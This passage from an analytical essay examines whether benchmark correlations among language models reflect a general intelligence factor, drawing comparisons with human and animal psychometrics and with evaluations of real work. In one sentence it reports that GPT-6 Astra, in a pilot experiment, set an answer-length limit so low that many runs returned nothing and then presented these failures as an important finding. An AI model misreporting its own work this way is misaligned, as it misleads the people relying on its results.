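In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated during childhood. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. They call this mutualism, a term from ecology, and compare the mind to a lake in which the water quality, plants and fish all benefit one another. Some lakes would be better than others in every respect, but no single underlying quality would cause the difference.

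In their mathematical model, each ability *x*ᵢ grows at this rate:

rate of growth = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(Σ*M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ)/*K*ᵢ

The first term describes growth without any help. It is rapid at first and stops at a limit, *K*ᵢ, which differs from person to person. The constant *a*ᵢ sets the speed. The second term adds the help from the other abilities, where *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when the rate is zero, which happens when:

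*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ*M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

Each ability therefore ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others. A person with an unusually high limit for memory becomes slightly better at everything.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. In the first two simulations, they drew the limit on each ability independently, so there was no common cause. When the abilities did not affect one another, their correlations were close to zero. When each ability helped all the others (every *M* was 0.05), the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The third simulation had no mutual help, but its limits had a correlation of 0.5, as a common cause would produce. Its results were almost the same as those with mutual help.

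Small changes in mutual help have large effects on the correlations in this model. Solving the equation for 16 abilities gives a correlation of 0.39 when every *M* is 0.046, and 0.73 when every *M* is 0.056. The first is close to the correlation in a broad human battery, and the second matches the one in language models. Real minds are more complicated, but the example shows that a small difference in what produces the correlations can lead to a large gap between them.

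The model can also produce group factors, if abilities of the same kind help one another more than they help the rest. If mutual help creates the correlations, the general factor should strengthen as children grow, but this is harder to confirm. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested the prediction in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. Omega hierarchical rose only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of the rise may have come from age groups taking different numbers of tests. Supporters of mutualism have published a rebuttal.

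### Overlapping executive processes

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, from 2016, resembles Thomson's but replaces his unspecified bonds with processes that psychologists already study. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, explain that tests draw on several executive processes, which control attention, and on processes specific to one kind of content. As Burgoyne et al. (2022) describe the theory, all tests correlate because they draw on the same pool of general processes, and similar tests correlate more strongly because they also share specific ones.

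Kovacs and Conway see the general factor as a result of the correlations rather than their cause. In a conference abstract, they report that data simulated without a single general ability still fit a model with a general factor at the top.

Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, is one of the main executive functions. Burkart and colleagues give its average correlation with the general factor as 0.72. This correlation fits process overlap theory, but it would also fit a common cause that consisted mostly of working memory.

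### Evidence from outside the tests in people

Burkart and colleagues review evidence that the human general factor is heritable, correlates with brain size and cortical thickness, and predicts school achievement, job performance, health and survival. It predicts such outcomes better than specific abilities do on their own. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, about half of the variance in intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80, and differences in intelligence are more heritable in adulthood than in childhood.

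This evidence shows that the tests measure something important, but most of it doesn't show that the correlations have a single cause. Genes could affect one general capacity or hundreds of small ones. In the mutualism model, genes affect the separate limits, and van der Maas and colleagues argue that this can explain why heritability rises with age. Schools and employers would value a high total score whether it came from one strength or several.

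The brain evidence is more informative because it tests particular possible causes. Estimates of the correlation between brain size and intelligence include 0.24, which Ilić used, and about 0.4, which Tredoux cites. Squaring these shows that brain size accounts for about 6 or 16 percent of the variance in intelligence, so it cannot be the main cause by itself. Burkart and colleagues describe general intelligence as a property of the whole brain system rather than any one part.

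### Validation in other animals

Burkart and colleagues want evidence that a statistical factor in animals reflects reasoning and flexible behaviour. Researchers first have to rule out simpler explanations, such as some animals being less fearful, more motivated or sharper-sighted than others. They also need to check whether the factor predicts performance on tasks outside the original test battery.

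Mice come closest to meeting these requirements. In one study, Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 43 mice on a learning battery and took 21 other measures, including swimming speed, balance and reactions to stress. General activity, physical ability and direct measures of fear did not explain the general factor, but mice that scored high on it explored more. Exploration does not seem to be the cause, because drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their learning. In other experiments, the factor predicted how efficiently mice searched a complex maze and whether they could work out the meaning of a new item by elimination. Training working memory also raised general scores.

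The evidence from other species is more limited. William Hopkins and colleagues estimated the heritability of the general factor in 99 chimpanzees at 53 percent, and found similar results when they retested 86 of them two years later. In bowerbirds, mating success is a rough equivalent of a life outcome, and it correlated with general scores in a study of 21 birds but not in a study of 11. Burkart and colleagues conclude that researchers have hardly begun to validate the factor in primates and birds.

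### Possible causes in language models

Krakauer contrasts two kinds of explanation for the correlations between benchmarks. The correlations could come from a shared mechanism, such as the transformer (the network design behind nearly all language models), or from shared training text and the steady improvement of later models.

But a feature that is identical in every model cannot explain why some models score higher than others. It can only affect how their other differences spread from one skill to another. In the mutualism simulations, for example, the amount of mutual help is the same for everyone and people differ only in their limits. A shared design could likewise let any extra training improve many skills at once.

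Training compute is the most obvious possible common cause, because it depends on both the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Researchers can also change it deliberately, which they cannot do with a person's brain size. Ilić and Gignac describe an experiment in which versions of Google's PaLM 2 model with 3.86 to 16.1 billion parameters took 27 benchmarks. Performance increased with size, though not linearly on every test. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation across a leaderboard. But benchmark scores still correlate strongly after adjustment for size or release date, so scale is probably not the only cause.

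Thomson's explanation also applies easily to models. Most benchmarks require a model to understand a written question, recall facts and follow instructions, so a model with these skills will do well on many benchmarks. Different models could learn different mixtures of such skills from their training texts. Ilić and Gignac suggest an explanation close to process overlap. In their study, a set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions had the highest loading, 0.96. They propose that mathematics requires precision, correcting errors across several steps and handling symbols, and that these skills are useful in other tasks too.

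Mutualism would mean that learning one skill during training makes others easier to learn. Scores from finished models cannot show this, so researchers would need to test many models repeatedly during training and see whether the correlations between skills grow. They would also have to exclude the earliest results, because scores near chance correlate weakly whatever the cause.

Finally, the common cause could be the developer. Companies know the benchmarks in advance and work to raise their scores on them. A company with more money and staff can improve its models' mathematics, programming and science skills at the same time, even if each requires separate training. Its models would then do better on every test without having a single general capacity.

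Krakauer compared models from two periods to try to distinguish a shared mechanism from the effects of a particular set of models. He removed the first principal component within each period and checked whether the remaining correlations were stable. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13, but the correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond hardly changed (−0.74 and −0.77). He calls the result mixed. With only seven models in each period, chance could explain much of the change, and even a stable pattern would not show that the general factor had one cause.

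Some of the outside evidence about people has an equivalent in models. Parameter count roughly corresponds to brain size, and the ability a fine-tuned model inherits from its base model roughly corresponds to heritability. The nearest equivalent of a life outcome is success in professional work. Benchmarks such as GDPval measure this and correlate strongly with academic benchmarks, but developers can still target them. Results from ordinary use would be a more independent check.

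### Achievement or intelligence

Even if the models' general factor had a single cause, it might not be intelligence. Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai argued in 2024 that intelligence is the capacity to complete new tasks, and that language models may instead show "artificial achievement", or expertise acquired in training. A student who passes an exam after practising every question on it shows achievement, but not necessarily an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

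Ilić and Gignac leave the question open for their 591 models. They discuss a proposal that the psychologist Douglas Detterman made in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions, for experts to write a new set of intelligence tests for computers. Programmers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests at the first level, but at the second the computer would have to manage with what it already had. Ilić and Gignac think language models partly meet the second standard, because developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. But they also cite evidence that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations. Krakauer overstates their position when he describes them as concluding in favour of achievement.

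The main reply is that language models do solve new problems. Krakauer cites Bubeck and colleagues' *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes GPT-4 solving novel tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. François Chollet argued in 2019 that enough training data can produce skill at a task without any general capacity to reason, so success on a task that only looks new is weak evidence of that capacity. Models that have solved open research problems have passed a stricter test, because the answers were not yet known and so could not have been in the training data.

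A model that solves new problems can do more than repeat what it has learned, but its success does not show that the general factor measures this ability. In people, the general factor covers both school knowledge and reasoning. Researchers could give many models problems written after their training ended and check how strongly those problems load on the factor found in familiar benchmarks.

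## What a stronger general factor implies about breadth of ability

When the general factor is stronger, a score on one test better predicts scores on other tests within the population used to estimate the factor. This does not show that any member of that population can do many different things, or do any of them well. The general factor can be very strong among systems with narrow abilities, and it can also be almost absent in a population of broad systems.

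### Predicting one score from another

If two tests correlate at *r*, predicting the second score from the first leaves errors with a standard deviation √(1 − *r*²) times that of the second test's scores. This is 68 percent at the language-model average correlation of 0.73 and 88 percent at the human average of 0.475. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, knowing one other score would therefore reduce the typical error to about 14 points for a language model and 18 points for a person.

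The table gives other consequences of the average correlation (r̄) in each population. The figures hold if all pairs of tests correlate equally, there are no group factors and scores are normally distributed. The third column is the chance that whichever of two members does better on one test also does better on another. The last column is the number of tests needed for the total score to have an omega hierarchical of at least 0.90.

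| Population | Spread left after one other score | Chance of the same order on another test | Spread left if the general factor is known exactly | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (r̄ = 0.185) | 98% | 56% | 90% | 40 |
| People (r̄ = 0.475) | 88% | 66% | 72% | 10 |
| Language models (r̄ = 0.73) | 68% | 76% | 52% | 4 |

Four benchmarks can therefore rank language models about as well as ten tests can rank people. This is useful because running many benchmarks is slow and expensive. Ilić and Gignac argue that a reliable general factor also justifies combining results into one overall score, as Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index.

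Even a perfect measure of the general factor would leave about half of the spread in scores on any one benchmark unexplained. Little of that half is measurement error, since most of the twelve benchmarks behind the 0.73 are very reliable. The rest of it comes from strengths and weaknesses that an overall score does not capture.

### Level and correlation

All these predictions are relative to the sample's average, which does not affect correlations. If five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent on a test, and a harder version lowers every score by 40 points, their average falls from 70 to 30 percent but the general factor does not change.

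A population of models can have a strong general factor and still lack broad ability. In one invented population, each model gets the same score on five tests, with scores ranging from 10 to 50 percent across models, and every model gets zero on a sixth. In a second invented population, the models score between 90 and 96 percent on all six tests, but there is no general factor because their small differences on one test are unrelated to their differences on the others.

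| | Narrow population | Broad population |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests 1 to 5 | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50%, the same on all five | 90–96% |
| Scores on test 6 | 0% | 90–96% |
| Average over six tests | 25% | 93% |
| r̄ | 1.00 | About 0 |
| Principal-component share | 100% | About 17% |

The 17 percent is the lowest possible share for six tests. The 100 percent covers only five tests, because every model gets the same score on the sixth. Those scores cannot correlate with anything, so an analyst has to leave the test out, which removes the clearest evidence that the models are narrow. If scores on the sixth test varied slightly at random, the analyst could keep it, but the share would still be 83 percent.

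Ilić dropped some tests from his first study because they were too hard for many models, but those tests were the most likely to show a weakness common to many models. Shared strengths also disappear from the analysis. Krakauer points out that a benchmark becomes useless for factor analysis once leading models score close to the maximum, because their scores no longer vary. A skill that every model has mastered, or that every model lacks, therefore adds nothing to the general factor.

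A high correlation implies that each model has a similar rank on different tests. With an r̄ of 0.73, the typical gap between one model's standardised scores on two tests is √(2 × 0.27), or about 0.73 standard deviations, compared with about 1.02 for people. In this relative sense, language models have more even profiles than people.

But a standard deviation is larger in a more varied sample, so this evenness may come from the sample rather than from the models. Differences that shift all of a member's scores equally strengthen the correlations between tests but don't change the gaps, in points, between that member's scores. Adding much weaker models to a leaderboard can therefore strengthen the general factor without making any model's scores more even.

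### Untested abilities in people and machines

If two tests correlate at 0.475, a person who scores two standard deviations above average on one can be expected to score about 0.95 standard deviations above average on the other. Psychologists can make this prediction with some confidence for a test the person has never taken, because they have correlations from hundreds of samples and know from test norms what an average person can do.

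An IQ score also lets us guess at abilities that IQ tests hardly cover. Nearly everyone who can define difficult words can also recognise a friend's face, learn the way to a new office and remember yesterday's conversation. Those abilities come with ordinary human development, so test designers can take them for granted.

None of this applies to a machine that gets the same score. A pocket calculator would do extremely well on an arithmetic test, but we can't use the correlation between arithmetic and vocabulary in people to predict its vocabulary, because that correlation describes how people differ from one another. Correlations between benchmarks across language models are a better basis for predicting what a language model can do, but they also describe only how models differ from one another. A model two standard deviations above average on one benchmark should be about 1.46 standard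 deviations above average on another, and that may still be a poor score if the average model can barely do the task.

The prediction also assumes that the new test resembles the old ones. Epoch AI describes two situations that would produce almost the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve each because customers want all of them.

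The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view because Anthropic's focus on agentic work has not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It doesn't regard this as strong evidence.

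The two possibilities lead to different predictions only for tasks that developers have not worked on. Epoch AI therefore suggests finding an unusual benchmark whose questions have not leaked into training data, and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general dimension. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model's training included, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so published benchmarks may give a misleading picture.

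If the general dimension is deep, a model's high score is a reason to expect it to do well at an unfamiliar job. If the dimension is contingent, a high score mainly shows that the developer had the money and data to improve many skills at once, and the model could easily do badly at a job nobody trained it for.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

Ilić and Gignac explain that Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai proposed in 2024 defining artificial general intelligence as a positive manifold among AI systems, meaning positive correlations between their scores on different tests, whatever their level of ability. This definition lets researchers calculate a general score for each system and study what predicts it, as psychologists do with people. But it also means that the narrow population would show artificial general intelligence and the broad one would not.

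Krakauer similarly argues that claims about a model approaching general intelligence should be about how the correlations between benchmarks change over time. He measures this with the effective dimensionality, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It is 1 if a single component explains all the variance and equals the number of tests if all the components are the same size. For his five main benchmarks, it is about 1.2. This is an estimate of how many ways the 19 models differ from one another, so it is not a count of what they can do.

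Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), instead define artificial general intelligence by level of ability, as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. They test AI systems on the group factors in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the standard hierarchy of human abilities, and give each system a score from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 means that it matches the adult in every area.

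Both definitions start from the same theory of human intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai use the general factor at the top of the theory's hierarchy, while Hendrycks and colleagues use the level below as a checklist. The checklist can assess a single system, but Gignac and Szodorai's definition cannot, because it relies on correlations, which require a sample of systems.

Language models from 2025 and earlier did not meet the second definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of artificial general intelligence, attributes this to their "jagged" profile. The models did very well in areas that depend on knowledge but had critical weaknesses elsewhere, particularly in storing long-term memories. The paper also notes that the definition does not specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when a person prompts it.

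An average across areas can hide this kind of weakness, because a high score in one area makes up for a low score in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore combines the scores with a generalised mean, which raises each area's score to a power, averages the results and then reverses the power. The paper varies the power, and lower powers give more weight to the weakest areas. The table shows the results for an even system that scores 60 in every area and an uneven one that scores 100 in half the areas and 20 in the other half.

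| Power | Name | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 60 | 60 |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean | 60 | 45 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 60 | 33 |

Summarising the results across a range of powers lowers GPT-5's score from 57 percent to about 24 percent. The paper justifies this penalty by arguing that an extreme weakness in one area usually impairs a person's overall functioning. That is often true, but the harsher penalties go too far. At a power of −1, a single zero makes the whole score zero, so a blind adult could score zero because of the visual tests alone. Few people would accept that as a measure of general intelligence. The choice of power is a judgment about how far strengths can make up for weaknesses, and test data can't settle it.

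### Measuring the generality of one system

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed a measure of generality that also works for a single system but does not depend on a human standard. It is based on how consistently a system succeeds at tasks of the same difficulty. An early version appears in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), and a 2021 paper in *Scientific Reports* applied the idea to natural and artificial intelligence.

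The calculation sorts tasks into groups by difficulty and finds the variance of the system's results within each group. Generality is the reciprocal of this variance, so it rises as results become more consistent. Imagine two systems that each solve 50 out of 100 tasks, with ten tasks at each of ten levels of difficulty. The first solves every task in the five easiest levels and none in the five hardest. Its results don't vary within any level, so its generality is infinite. The second solves half the tasks at each level, perhaps because it can do arithmetic of any difficulty but can't read. Its variance at every level is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so its generality is 1/0.25 = 4.

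The difference also shows in a graph of success against difficulty, where a steeper drop means greater generality. The first system's curve drops straight from 100 percent to zero where the tasks become too hard, while the second system's curve is flat at 50 percent.

A system that fails every task has infinite generality, as does one that solves every task, because both are perfectly consistent. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* accepts this consequence and treats capability as a separate quantity. If two perfectly general systems differ in capability, the more capable one is at least as good at every level of difficulty. Breadth, meaning the ability to do many tasks to a given standard, requires both generality and capability.

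The result also depends on whether difficulty is judged for humans or for machines. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a computer, while recognising a cup from an odd angle is easy for a person and used to be hard for a computer. A machine's results will therefore look inconsistent when tasks are ranked by their difficulty for humans, even if they are orderly when tasks are ranked by their difficulty for machines.

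A newer approach replaces the single scale of difficulty with several. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scoring guides for the demands a task can make, such as knowledge, reasoning or metacognition (judging one's own thinking). An automated system uses the guides to rate each task. A model's results on the rated tasks give its ability profile, which can show whether the model usually fails because it lacks specialised knowledge or because the reasoning is too demanding. Two models with the same benchmark score can have very different profiles.

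They applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. The profiles predicted whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, and were more accurate than methods that learn directly from the text of the questions. The advantage was greatest for new tasks and new benchmarks, where an overall score is least helpful. Because the method rates demands on fixed scales, adding other models to the sample doesn't change a model's profile, though it can change the model's position on a general factor.

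Zhou and colleagues say that ordinary benchmarks have had limited power to explain or predict what general-purpose systems do, because performance on one task transfers poorly to others. This is compatible with average correlations of 0.7 or 0.8, because the two findings concern different predictions. A strong general factor predicts which of two models will do better on a set of questions. Someone who wants to use a model for a particular job needs to know whether it will succeed, which also depends on what the job demands.

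### Uneven performance in current models

Models with similar overall scores can differ widely in how well they do real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent of the standard for an employee's work, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. None of the six fully met the standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

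The result was different in an earlier round, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The previous versions of the two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65 percent. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's style.

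The tasks are few and come from one organisation, so they are weak evidence about work in general. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing it is part of the reason no model met the standard on any task.

On another test of professional work, the same two companies' models rank in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite being weak at software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found a similar pattern in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. That model scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematics, but its 164 on the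 software engineering index was behind Fable 5.1's 167. If models differed only in general ability, the same model would lead on every test.

Freelance projects show even larger gaps. The Remote Labor Index gives models real commissions in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

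A success rate twice as high does not by itself indicate a separate ability, because long projects magnify small differences. One serious mistake can spoil the whole result. If a project has 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete 36 percent of projects without an error. At 92 percent per step, it will complete only 19 percent. The 17-point gap on Epoch AI's tasks is harder to explain this way, because models got credit for each part of the standard they met.

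Models with similar overall scores also differ in what they do when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline to answer. In November 2026, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October, the figures were 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The models were not all running at the same effort setting, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide range. Benchmarks that report only the percentage correct cannot show this difference, because they count a wrong answer the same as no answer.

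Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three neuropsychological tests, and the results show unevenness within a single skill. On the image version of the box-searching test, the models' scores covered the whole scale, from 0 to 1, while the eleven people who took it mostly scored near the top. Adding a text description raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text only repeated information already in the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of an easy version, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

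People and models also had difficulty with different versions of the tests. On matrix puzzles made of pictures, people averaged 81 percent, far above any of the models. On a version made of letters and symbols, a small group of people got only about 44 percent right, and several models did better. Haznitrama and colleagues ranked the test conditions by how difficult they were for people and for each model, then compared the rankings. The rankings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as closely as people's matched one another, but for the other eight models the correlation with people was close to zero or negative. Knowing what a score on the picture version means for a person would therefore tell us little about what the same score means for a model. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may have fewer problems with images.

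Recent models seem to have fewer obvious gaps. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor who studies entrepreneurship, describes testing Fable 5.2 before its release on a deliberately varied set of jobs. The model turned a small keyboard into a games console without instructions, and drew up a business plan after reading public agendas from 201 local governments. It also rebuilt a famously demanding literature course as a website, in which Mollick found no major factual errors. But the first version of the website was dull, the second was childish, and the model did not identify either problem until he pointed it out.

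Mollick concludes that the model is almost an artificial general intelligence, and that its weaknesses are now mostly in taste and judgment rather than simple errors. These are one user's impressions, without scoring or a comparison group. Still, trying one system on many different jobs tests its breadth directly, which a table of correlations cannot do.

### Restricted range among the best models

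Differences between leading models are compatible with a strong general factor. The best models all have similarly high general ability, so they differ mostly in abilities specific to particular tasks. Correlations between tests are lower among university students for the same reason.

The average correlation, r̄, determines the size of the effect. When r̄ is 0.73, the general factor accounts for 73% of the variance on each test and everything else accounts for 27%. The table shows how r̄ changes when a group of models differs less in general ability but just as much in everything else.

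| Spread in general ability, compared with the full sample | r̄ within the group |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.73 |
| Half | 0.40 |
| A quarter | 0.14 |

The leading models are close together on Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a score of 166 to both Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1, just behind two models tied for first place. Lee gives 164 to Fable 5.1 and 166 to GPT-6 Astra. The two sources differ by two points on Fable 5.1, the same as the gap Lee reports between it and GPT-6 Astra, so the index cannot reliably rank the leaders.

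Scores from the data company Mercor show how unstable correlations become in such a group. Mercor lists scores for five models on GDPval, a public set of professional tasks, and on its own extended version of that set.

| Model | Public tasks | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
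| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

The two sets of scores correlate at −0.63, although both are meant to measure the same kind of work. Without Fable 5, the correlation is +0.70. One unusual result can change the sign because there are only five models, all within eight points of one another on each version. The other four models may also have benefited more than Fable 5 from training on material similar to the public tasks, but these scores alone can't confirm that.

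Restricted range can also explain large gaps on a single task. Two models with the same general ability should typically differ by √(2 × 0.27), or 0.73 standard deviations, on any one test. If the standard deviation across all models is 25 points, this is about 18 points. People with the same general ability would differ by even more, about 1.02 standard deviations, so we should expect uneven profiles in people too.

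The 17-point gap on Epoch AI's work tasks is harder to explain because it is an average over several tasks, so independent strengths and weaknesses should partly cancel out. With 11 tasks, the number in the October round, the typical gap between two equally able models would shrink from 18 points to about 5 or 6. The much larger gap suggests that Fable 5.2 has an advantage across many of these tasks that has little effect on the index. This would be a group factor for this kind of work, but there are too few tasks and models to establish one.

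The differences still matter to someone choosing a model, even when restricted range is taken into account. A company deciding between the two leaders needs to know which is better at its own work. Knowing that both are far better than a model from 2023 doesn't help with that, and the general factor gives almost no information about it when the two have the same overall score.

Restricted range is also irrelevant to weaknesses that all models share. If Epoch AI gave its work tasks to every major model since 2023, the scores would probably rise steadily with overall ability and correlate strongly with the index. The tasks would then strengthen the general factor, even though no model could do the work to an employee's standard.
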